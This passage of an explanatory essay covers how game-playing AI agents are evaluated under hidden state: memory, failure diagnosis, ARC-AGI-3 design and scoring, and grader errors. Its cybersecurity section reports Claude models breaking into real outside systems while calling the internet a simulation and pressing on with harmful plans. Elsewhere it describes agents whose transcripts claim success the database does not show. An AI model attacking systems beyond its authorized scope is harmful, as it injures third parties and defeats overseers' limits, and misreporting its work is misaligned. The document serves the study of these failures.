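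The need for a history is especially clear in the game g50t. Rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player must plan paths so ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. A frame shows where a ghost is, but the ghost's next steps depend on what the player did before rewinding. GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG averaged 56.3% on this game.

Fox and colleagues also tested memory from one game to the next in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single run can take more than 10,000 actions. Each agent played five games in a row, and the log carried over between them. The score estimates how likely a human who had got that far would be to win. In the first game, the log gave a modest advantage. Over all five, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, while Kimi K3's averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. The five games used the same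 random seed, so some of the improvement may have come from recognizing parts of the dungeon rather than from better play.

### What a summary can erase

Suppose a game has a lever in one room and a bridge in the next. Each pull of the lever switches the bridge between solid and false, but the lever springs back and the bridge always looks the same. The bridge starts solid. Anna's agent pulls the lever twice and Ben's pulls it three times, and then both agents walk to the bridge. They see the same frame, but Anna's agent can cross safely and Ben's will fall.

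Now suppose both harnesses compact the record before the agents step onto the bridge, and both produce the same summary: "Explored the lever room. Pulled the lever several times, no visible effect. Next, cross the bridge." The agents then have the same frame and memory, but their correct next moves differ. By Lehmann and colleagues' proposition, this summary is not a sufficient memory.

The missing fact is whether the lever was pulled an even or odd number of times, which takes one bit to store. A thousand-word summary of both rooms could omit it, while the note "lever pulled 3 times" would preserve it. It is easy to leave out because neither agent had seen the lever do anything.

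Dropping old messages can be even worse than summarizing them vaguely. If the first of the three pulls is missing from the record, Ben's agent will count two. Even an agent that knew exactly how the lever worked would then conclude that the bridge was solid and confidently step onto it.

| Form of memory | What it keeps | What it can lose in the lever game |
|---|---|---|
| Recent messages only | The latest frames and moves | Early pulls, which makes the count wrong |
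| Free notes | Whatever the model chose to write | The count, if the model thought the lever was decoration |
| Summary | The main points of a long record | The exact number of pulls |
| Preserved reasoning | Guesses, plans and the reasons for moves | The count, if the agent never thought about it or compaction removed it |
| Full log with search | Every frame and action | Nothing about the pulls, but the agent has to look them up |

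If Ben's agent falls and gets another attempt, a full log lets it review all its pulls and crossings and work out the connection. Fox and colleagues describe their log as lossless, which is true of the frames and actions, but it only summarizes the agent's plan and so loses much of the reasoning behind each move. Keeping that reasoning can save an agent from repeating hours of analysis, but it can also preserve a mistaken conclusion, as the wrong map labels did in Pokémon Red.

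An agent can also forget most of its conversation and still do well if it stores the right facts elsewhere. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs that uses a small open-source model. The Duck keeps only the system prompt and recent messages, but it plays by writing and running Python in a live session. A variable in such a session can outlast the message that created it, so such an agent could forget the lever room and still have the number of pulls.

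## How can one tell why an agent succeeded or failed?

An agent that steps onto the false bridge may have lost count of its lever pulls, may never have learned what the lever does, or may think that falling is the way out. These causes need different fixes but produce the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to read the transcript, the record of what the agent received, wrote and did, and often has to rerun the agent under changed conditions.

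### Five causes and their signs

The causes below follow a fact on its way from the environment to the agent's move.

| Cause of failure | Sign in the transcript |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the fact | No frame, map or reply before the mistake contains it |
| The agent received the fact but didn't keep it | The fact appears early on, but is missing from the notes and the conversation when the agent needs it |
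| The agent kept the evidence but misread it | The agent's description contradicts the frame or note in front of it |
| The agent believed the fact but didn't act on it | The agent states the fact correctly, then makes a move that ignores it |
| The agent mistook the goal or the situation | The moves form a sensible plan for some other goal or game |

A human player can help check whether an agent failed because it was shown too little information. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had someone play the opening levels of a few games with only the information its models received. The player completed them, so that information was enough to get that far.

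Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes an agent that received a fact and then lost it. The language model Kimi K3 delivered a parcel to Professor Oak around its 840th action. About 300 actions later, it rewrote its notes, left out the delivery, and planned to collect the parcel again. It walked back to its home town and circled the laboratory. Eventually it noticed that it already owned a Bulbasaur and a Pidgey, and inferred that the opening events must be over.

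An error from misreading one frame can remain in an agent's map after the agent reads later frames correctly. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Pac-Man agent that builds a map from screenshots. The agent once placed Pac-Man one cell away from his true position, inside a wall. Because the player can stand only on floor, the software changed that wall to floor in the map. The agent read the next position correctly, but the wall was still missing from the map.

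The fourth cause includes both the belief-action gap and bad planning. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text game in which the player must give each guest at a haunted inn a room that breaks none of that guest's taboos. Claude Opus 5 stated the taboos correctly but filled the rooms one guest at a time, which left no safe room for a later guest. In the next round it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

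An agent's mistake about its situation may do no harm. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that Claude Fable 5 played 2,000 turns of Pokémon Sapphire with notes that called the game Ruby. The model never checked which version it was playing, but the two games are nearly the same, and it hedged where they differ, for example by writing "Team Aqua/Magma" for the villains.

A failure can have several causes, and an early cause can hide a later one. For example, if an agent never received a fact, you can't tell from its transcript whether it would have used that fact.

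### What ARC Prize found in 160 replays

ARC Prize looked for the causes of failure in 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified one key that turned the container and another that applied the paint. It never concluded that it should turn the container to the right position before dipping it, and it scored 0%.

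The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the pattern-changing tile, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. In cd82, it drew on games about falling sand and flood-filling with color. It inferred how the whole game worked from a resemblance in one part of the picture, then wasted actions on moves that made sense only in the familiar game.

A model could pass a level without learning its mechanics. The first level of ka59 was forgiving enough for Opus 4.7 to complete it in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The second level required pushing pieces and matching their shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept trying to fill the targets by clicking on them and never recovered.

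The two models failed in different ways, which their scores don't show. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In the game ar25, it recognized that the pieces moved as mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

This analysis calls for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the default test, which produced the official score, so ARC Prize read explanations from a separate mode that asked for them. Second, the standard harness deleted each model's private reasoning after every move, so a model that failed to build on an insight may have lost it. Fox and colleagues tested coding agents that could keep files and run programs, and these agents did well in cd82. Some of what looks like poor reasoning in these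 replays may therefore come from the harness.

### A badge won partly from memory

Success needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. It published no code, step count or cost. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (July 2026) tested the claim with a homemade harness and a Chinese fan translation of the game.

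On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns its own summary replaced the conversation. It won the first of the game's eight gym badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Fable 5 had reached the road beyond the gym when the run ended at 2,000 turns.

Hu was ready to publish this as a successful replication, then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur, Fable 5 wrote that its rival would take Charmander and start a battle. It wrote that it should then walk north to Viridian City, pick up "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and bring it back in exchange for a Pokédex. The game had shown none of this, and didn't give the model the parcel until turn 219. Much later, the model recognized an ordinary opponent on Route 3 by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. It also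 used the English names of towns and characters throughout, although the screen showed only Chinese.

Hu acknowledges that a model's account of its own thinking may be wrong. But the screen hadn't shown the parcel's name, so the model must have learned it in training.

Fable 5's prompt included an instruction to trust only the screen and its notes. It also included a warning that the notes were past guesses, which Hu added after an earlier run in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. That model then followed the note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. *On getting unstuck* describes a similar problem in Pokémon Red, where Claude wrote down wild guesses and then treated them as facts.

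A false note does the most damage when it stops the agent from running the test that would refute it. In one of Li and colleagues' games, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent added a rule to its own prompt against trying many others, including one that would have worked.

### What recall does and doesn't explain

Fable 5 recalled a route, a list of errands and the names to look for, so it didn't have to infer them. It still had to work out where it was standing and which button to press next, because recall couldn't supply either. When it walked into a ledge on Route 1, it searched along the ledge for a gap, got through, and wrote down that ledges can be crossed only downward. It also had to read low-resolution Chinese text and manage its battles.

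Results from older models show that recall isn't enough. Pokémon guides were on the internet long before 2025, yet the best model in Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 0.48% completion across ten games when playing from raw frames. It didn't reach the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal. The same model beat Pokémon Blue with a harness that provided a minimap and path-finding tools.

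How much recall contributed to the badge is harder to say. Kimi K3, which had knowledge of FireRed's story but not its maps, got only as far in 1,999 actions as Fable 5 had in about 700. But Kimi K3 may also be worse than Fable 5 at reading the screen. Hu also ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, where its knowledge seemed vaguer. It failed to cross one early road in 763 turns, but that road may be harder, and there was only one run of each game.

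Telling a model not to use prior knowledge doesn't solve the problem, because a model that fully followed the instruction couldn't recognize a dialogue box or a health bar. Fable 5 arguably followed the rule as worded, because it waited for the screen to confirm the rival's choice before moving on.

### Altered and newly made games

A better test uses a game the model can't have memorized. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu ran Fable 5 in the same harness on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game with a new story. The game's Chinese translation appeared in January 2026.

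| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get there | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Times the log noted repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The model still learned a good deal. It worked out which water it could cross and won a rematch against a recruit who had beaten it. But it couldn't turn what it saw into a lasting map. At turn 456 it walked past a building it identified as probably a Pokémon Center. At turn 1,570 it got an errand that required going there, but it wandered back to its base instead. Near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was.

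Hu points out that the new game also has a harder opening maze, so the table doesn't isolate the value of recall. The model also had some useful knowledge of the new game, because the player's base is a warehouse it remembered from FireRed. As a next experiment, Hu proposes rearranging FireRed's map and keeping everything else the same. A model that relied on the old map would then walk in the wrong direction.

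Changing only a game's appearance is a weaker test because a model may still recognize the game and use memorized strategies. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of simple games, such as tic-tac-toe with new markers and no name. The models played about as well as before, and they often identified the original game from its rules in their reasoning. Researchers can check in advance whether a model already knows a game by showing it screenshots and asking it to explain the game. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), the games from existing benchmarks failed this check because the model could describe their mechanics from memory.

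Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with new hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times. The researchers measured learning by subtracting the average score in the first few rounds from the average in the last few. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points on a normalized scale when it kept full records of earlier rounds, but 0.3 when it forgot each round before the next. This is good evidence that the improvement came from experience in the game.

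An agent can repeat what worked without knowing why. In a game about a king's food preferences, GPT-5 Mini chose dishes by their position on the menu. Li and colleagues tested for such habits by changing the characters, objects or layout in every round while keeping the rule the same. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points per round, while Opus 5's fell from 4.10 to 3.51. In an office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch.

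The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reached an average peak score of 81.8, compared with 84.3 for the best human players. That comparison favors the humans, because the researchers picked the top scorer among 21 to 30 people for each game. Averaged over all rounds, the agent scored 62.3 and those top players scored 53.5.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

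An agent can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and said there was no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time and without the context, and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question.

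Some of that difference is reasonable. The copies were asked a direct question, and they hadn't read the false statement in the prompt that gave Mythos 5 good reason to expect a simulation. But even a strong expectation should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the internet is real rises only from 1% to about 4%. After ten such independent observations, it is above 99.9%. An agent that explains away each observation separately will keep believing that it is in a simulation.

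An internal research model made a similar mistake after testing whether its internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had taken 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence one piece at a time took 66% that way.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead misjudged what it was allowed to do. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

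In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation and says it shouldn't have relied on the models' own statements about what they believed. Its later tests on Mythos 5 show why. Researchers restarted the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies saying that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the next step towards the plan about 45% of the time, as it had before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. Because the model was just as likely to continue when most of its replies said the internet might be real, a mistaken belief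 can't be the whole explanation.

### Revealing one hidden fact at a time

The same approach works for ordinary failures. The researcher saves the game and the agent's context shortly before the mistake, reveals one hidden fact, lets the agent play on, and compares the results with runs in which nothing was revealed. Each condition needs many runs, because the agent may succeed or fail by luck.

Suppose agents A, B and C have each pulled the lever three times, so the bridge is false. An agent has to pull the lever once more to cross safely. A researcher adds one sentence to the agent's next observation and runs each condition 50 times. The numbers in this table are invented.

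| Added sentence | A crosses safely | B crosses safely | C crosses safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| "The lever is gray." | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| "You have pulled the lever three times." | 45 | 12 | 9 |
| "Each pull switches the bridge between solid and false." | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| "Falling ends the level." | 10 | 12 | 44 |
| The number of pulls and the effect of a pull | 46 | 45 | 10 |

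Agent A already knew what the lever does but had lost count, so it needs a better memory. Agent B needed both facts about the lever, and the researcher could discover this only by revealing them together. Neither fact affected Agent C, which had mistaken the drop for a route to the exit and succeeded once it learned that falling ends the level. The remark about the lever's color shows that an extra sentence doesn't help by itself. Differences of two or three runs are probably chance.

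*ReplayRCA* (2026) applies this kind of control to an agent's actions. The software restores the state before a suspect action, replaces the action, and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action from the same point. If the agent often succeeds with the original action too, that action wasn't the main problem.

The agent has to continue live after the change. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that an edited transcript can't show whether the agent would have recovered from a fault or passed it on.

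Wang and colleagues used a more limited version of the method on their Pac-Man agent. Before each move, a program rejects any option that looks too dangerous. In 292 of 431 recorded states, it rejected every option tested. The program often didn't know which way the ghosts were heading, and the picture helped little because the ghosts' pupils follow Pac-Man, not their direction of travel. When the researchers supplied the true headings, the number of states with every option rejected fell to 92. Supplying exact pixel positions instead left it at 292. The program was therefore missing the ghosts' headings, but the researchers didn't replay the games, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have won more of them with that information.

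*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses memory failures by asking an agent the same question under three conditions. The agent first answers using its own memory. Next, a program finds the relevant entries in that memory for it. Finally, the agent receives the original passages from its history. If the second condition fixes the answer, the agent had stored the fact but failed to find it. If only the third does, the fact was missing or damaged in memory. If the agent still fails, it had the evidence and misused it. In the second condition, the program also includes any similar but wrong values, so that it doesn't simply give the agent the answer.

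Removing a suspect memory is a different test from correcting it. In *StateWise* (2026), agents completed 80.7% of tasks when one important record was correct and 45.3% when it was deleted, which was only modestly better than when it was false. The agents needed the correct information, so removing a false record wasn't enough.

Revealing a fact to an agent may also help for reasons other than the fact's content, such as drawing attention to something or changing the format of the prompt. Xie and colleagues controlled for this when they gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's actual beliefs, by also testing it with the same kind of numbers in shuffled order. It chose better with the actual beliefs, so the content mattered.

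When an agent receives information can also affect what it does. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when this message was the last thing it read. When the message came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40% of runs, although the message was still in its context. A researcher who tried only the first placement might conclude that the model had acted harmfully just because it lacked the information.

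## How should a test with hidden state be built and scored?

A failure is much easier to explain if the test hides only the facts it is about. A designer can start by listing everything that affects the result but doesn't appear in the current observation. In the game with the lever and the bridge, the list includes how many times the lever has been pulled, what a pull does, where the exit is, and that falling ends the level. The designer then decides which of these the test is about and shows or states the rest.

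| Hidden fact | Test of memory | Test of working out a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pulls so far | Hidden | Shown on a counter |
| Effect of a pull | Stated | Hidden |
| Falling ends the level | Stated | Stated |
| Location of the exit | Stated | Stated |

An agent that falls in the memory test has probably lost count, because the designer has told it everything else.

The list also helps the designer find shortcuts. The bridge starts out solid, so an agent that never touches the lever crosses safely without remembering anything. To prevent this, the designer could put a random number of doors, from one to six, before the bridge and make each door open only after a pull of the lever. An agent that always walks straight across would still survive half of the rounds, so one success is weak evidence of memory. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds in a row is about one in a million.

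### Can anyone solve the task from the interface alone?

The most direct way to check whether a test can be solved from its observations is to have people play it with the same pictures, buttons and instructions as the agent. If someone succeeds, the observations contain enough information. If everyone fails, the cause is less clear, because the players may have been bored or careless.

Human players also remember their earlier moves, even when the harness deletes the agent's earlier moves from its record. To test whether the harness keeps enough information, the designer could replace the human player after every move and give each new player only the notes and frames that the agent would have. If players fail this way at a task that single players complete, the harness drops something that the task requires.

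The score of an agent that receives the hidden facts provides an upper bound. Suppose a model crosses the bridge safely in 55% of rounds, and in 95% when a counter shows the number of pulls. Hiding the count lowers its score by 40 points. If the model reached only 60% with the counter, most of its failures would not be due to memory. The bound can be low, as in Joshi's chess variant, where even a tracker that could read the game's internal state couldn't reliably beat guessing.

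An agent without the hidden facts may be unable to reach this upper bound. In the earlier example with two doors and a switch, an agent that knows the right door needs 10 actions, but the best strategy without that knowledge needs 12. If the designer uses 10 as the standard, agents lose points for not knowing hidden information.

A program can also search for histories that look alike but need different actions. If only the latest frames look alike, the task requires memory, as a memory test should. If everything the agent has received and done is the same, the agent can only guess. For example, if the bridge starts out solid or false at random and nothing shows which, two rounds can be identical up to the edge of the bridge, although the agent should step forward in one and pull the lever again in the other. No agent can survive more than half of such rounds on average, unless the game offers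 a safe way to test the bridge. The program should compare the histories that the agent receives, after the harness has deleted or summarized any part of them.

### How ARC Prize tests its games

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game and was prompted to finish after 20 minutes and cut off at 30. They earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. Otherwise, the developers studied where players got stuck and revised the game. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135 games.

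According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same prompt and list of actions, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. However, people saw a colored picture, while models received a grid of color numbers.

Two full solutions are strong evidence that a game is solvable, because hardly anyone could complete six or more levels of an unfamiliar game by luck, but they don't show that most people can solve it.

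| Public game | Plays | Plays that completed every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

People completed the whole game in 42% of these plays. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game had at least two solvers. Two games, sp80 and bp35, had exactly two, in 12 and 14 plays respectively. The published counts don't rule out the possibility that ARC Prize kept adding players until a second one succeeded, which would make the requirement weaker than it sounds.

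A game that people can solve may also be beatable by random search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that this was true of some of the early games. The agent that won the preview competition learned which actions changed the picture and concentrated its search on those. It completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions.

ARC Prize now runs random players on every game before accepting it. A run of up to 50,000 steps checks for levels that a player can win by accident. In a run of a million steps, the random player must not beat any level after the first. Another million-step run covers all levels and also checks for crashes, invalid frames and inconsistent hidden state.

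These runs can't detect very small chances of winning. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 attempts. If random play wins a level once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is about a 37% chance that such a run will never win it.

ARC Prize therefore uses a more exact method, the state graph, for rare wins. A program starts at the beginning of a level, tries every valid action and adds a node for each new state. Each node combines the frame with the hidden state, so the program merges two routes only if they reach the same frame and the same hidden state. In the lever game, a graph built from frames alone would wrongly merge the routes of Anna's agent and Ben's agent at the edge of the bridge.

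For a player that chooses at random, the chance of winning from a node is the average, over the available actions, of the chance at the node each action leads to. A won node counts as 1 and a lost node as 0. If the graph is too large to complete, the program can calculate bounds on this chance, for example by counting unexplored nodes first as losses and then as wins. A designer could also use the graph to list nodes that share a frame but need different actions.

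ARC Prize's limit for random play is one win in 10,000 tries. The chance of winning the first level of ls20 at random is exactly 1 in 355, which is 28 times the limit. *ARC-AGI-3* allows this because the first level of each game is a tutorial that introduces the controls and the basic idea without instructions. This has little effect on scores, since the first of ls20's seven levels carries only 1/28 of the game's weight.

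### From action counts to a score

RHAE starts from the number of actions that a human baseline player needs to complete a level, h, and the number that the agent needs, a. The ratio h ÷ a is 1 if they are equally efficient and falls as the agent uses more actions. The level score is the square of this ratio:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 0.01, or 1%. Without squaring, the score would be 10%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to distinguish near-human efficiency more clearly from much slower play.

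The baseline is the upper median among first-time players who completed the level. With four or five such players, it is the third-fastest. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so the baseline there is the slower of the two. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, which helps explain how the average tester could score only 48% by OpenAI's estimate.

ARC Prize weights each level's score by the level's number when it computes a game's score, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that fails only the last level can score at most 15 ÷ 21, or 71%. The total score is the average over all games.

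Without a cap, an agent that finds a shortcut and needs only two actions where people need 20 would get a level score of 100, or 10,000%. ARC Prize therefore caps the level score, but published versions of the cap differ. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the cap rose from 1.0 to 1.15 on April 14. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3*, dated six days later, limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.3225, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limit the level score itself to 1.15, as Lehmann and colleagues do.

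This can change the result. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent takes 10 actions on each of the first five levels and 40 on the last.

| Version of the cap | Levels 1–5 | Level 6 | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 1.15 each | 0.25 | 89.3% |
| Formula in *ARC-AGI-3* | 1.3225 each | 0.25 | 101.6%, reduced to 100% |

### Does charging for every action discourage sensible exploration?

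Every action counts towards RHAE, whether the agent uses it to learn the rules or to carry out a plan. The human baseline comes from first attempts, so it also includes the actions people used to learn the game. The comparison would be unfair if those players had already known the game.

The choice of baseline player still matters. Suppose ten people play the level with two doors. Six press the switch and finish in 12 actions. The other four guess, and two finish in 10 actions and two in 30. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player, who here needed 10 actions. An agent that pressed the switch would have scored (10 ÷ 12)², or 69%, because two people guessed right. The baseline is now the upper median, which here is 12 actions, so the same agent scores 100%. ARC Prize made the change partly because it had found a level where an early choice, made without enough information,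 could make the best result impossible.

With the new baseline, an agent that guesses scores 115% when it succeeds and 16% when it fails, or about 66% on average. An agent that tests first therefore scores higher on average.

The level weights also make early exploration worthwhile. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first of six levels loses 3.6 points of its game score. If what it learns lets it match the baseline on level 6 instead of taking twice as many actions, it gains 21.4 points.

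A stronger objection is that the action limit can keep slow learners from reaching later levels. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent stopped on level 2 of six can't attempt levels 3 to 6, which carry 86% of the weight. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because such an agent could earn at most 4% for the level it was on, but that reasoning leaves out the later levels.

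RHAE does not penalize thinking. On the last level of ka59, Lehmann and colleagues' agent spent a long time revising its program while taking only three actions, then finished the level in 88 more. Leaving computation out of the score suits a benchmark that measures how much an agent learns from each action, but anyone paying for the computation needs a separate cost figure.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the squared penalty and the cap make RHAE nearly a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches the best human. The baseline is now the median successful player, not the best, but the cap does hide differences at the top. Claude Opus 5 reached it on 171 of 183 public levels and GPT-5.6 Sol on 167. Both scored 100.00 with Tycho, although Opus 5 used 14.5% fewer actions. Some of the yes-or-no pattern comes from the agents themselves. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions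 than people even in games it could solve, but found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

A high score is misleading if the agent, or the people who built its harness, had already seen the games. ARC Prize publishes 25 games and withholds 110 others with largely different mechanics. It tests commercial models on 55 of the withheld games, called the semi-private set, and requires the companies to agree not to keep the data. These games still pass through the companies' computers, so some leakage is possible. The other 55 are for the ARC Prize competition, and very few people have access to them. The games have four-character codes for names so that the names don't hint at the goal.

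A model can benefit from familiarity with a benchmark without having seen any private answers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles made of number grids, the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct ARC color code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but much weaker evidence that private puzzles had leaked, because the public puzzles use the same color code.

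Training on similar puzzles can inflate a score even when the test puzzles are private. A company could have a model generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then no longer be new in any important way. ARC Prize therefore tries to make games that differ from one another. It considers two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

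Answers can also leak through the harness. While developing Tycho, Lehmann and colleagues found that they hadn't isolated the agent well enough from the internet and files outside its workspace. With such access, an agent might read the rules in a public game's source code.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores over time. A shrinking gap could mean that models have been learning from the semi-private games. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize's documents conflict on this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set fit the paper's description better. The comparison also becomes useless once models score close to 100% on both sets.

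Keeping test games private makes the results harder to check. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a Stanford page about the benchmark of the same name, ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only from the public set, so outsiders see only the overall score for the private sets.

### When the grader gets it wrong

The grader also has only partial information about what happened. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reported that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, could win all 25 public games, ten of them in a single step. Lehmann and colleagues found that the evaluation software behind these results handled a win, a lost game and a missing reply the same way, and the agent recorded all three as solved.

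Liew's own results give several reasons to doubt the reported wins. Every game has at least six levels, so nobody can win a game with a single action. The paper lists tu93 as won after 50 presses of the same key, but tu93 limits the player's moves, so the agent more likely ran out of moves. A random player with 200 actions per game won nothing, although it should often have pressed the supposedly winning button.

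The scores also suggest this. Liew's agent scored 0.2116 on the public games, which is exactly four games at 1.3225 each, divided by 25. The agent apparently received the highest possible efficiency score for every supposed win. Liew disclosed that an error message came just before the wins in ft09, but still counted them.

A designer can catch this kind of mistake by testing the grader before use on a known win, a known loss, a crash and an agent that does nothing. Only the win should pass. Lehmann and colleagues also replayed their agent's recorded actions through ARC Prize's official system and used its result to determine whether the agent had won. Replaying the actions works because the games are deterministic.

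Many tasks don't allow an exact replay, so the grader has to check the final state or read the transcript. Suppose an agent has to order a mug from an online shop. The transcript ends with "Your order is complete", but the shop's database contains no order. Checking the database catches this failure, which a grader that reads only the agent's last message would miss.

Even if the database contains the order, the agent may also have canceled another order or used a discount code from a private file. A check for the mug alone would miss either action, but the transcript would probably show it.

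| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the final state | Whether the required result exists | How the agent achieved it, and changes the check doesn't cover |
| Reading the transcript | Which steps the agent took, including shortcuts | Effects that the harness didn't record, and reasons the model didn't write down |
| Replaying the actions | Whether the recorded actions really produce the result | Why the agent chose them |

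Transcripts are also easy to misjudge. The language-model grader in Arjmandi's agent, for example, approved wrong rules. A designer can reduce these risks by using the final state to decide whether the agent passed, then reading a sample of transcripts from both passes and failures, since reading only the failures would miss any false wins.

### What a report has to state

Karten and colleagues compare Pokémon agents on five features of the system around the model: its tools, memory, feedback, fine-tuning and way of representing the game's state. A report on any test with hidden state should describe these features and how the researchers ran and graded the test.

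Researchers should report exactly what the model received at each step, including anything copied from the game's memory. They should also report what the harness kept, deleted or summarized, since changing this alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning effort.

Tools affect the comparison with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. ARC Prize therefore treats GPT-6 Astra's results with PRO-LONG, where the model could write programs, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

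The report should also give the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each game, keeping the better of two runs for each game raises its expected success rate to 75% without making it more capable. Using a single run avoids this problem but leaves more to chance. ARC Prize uses single runs and doesn't average them. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at a reasoning effort of "none" and 17.5% at "low". One run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether the extra reasoning lowered the score.

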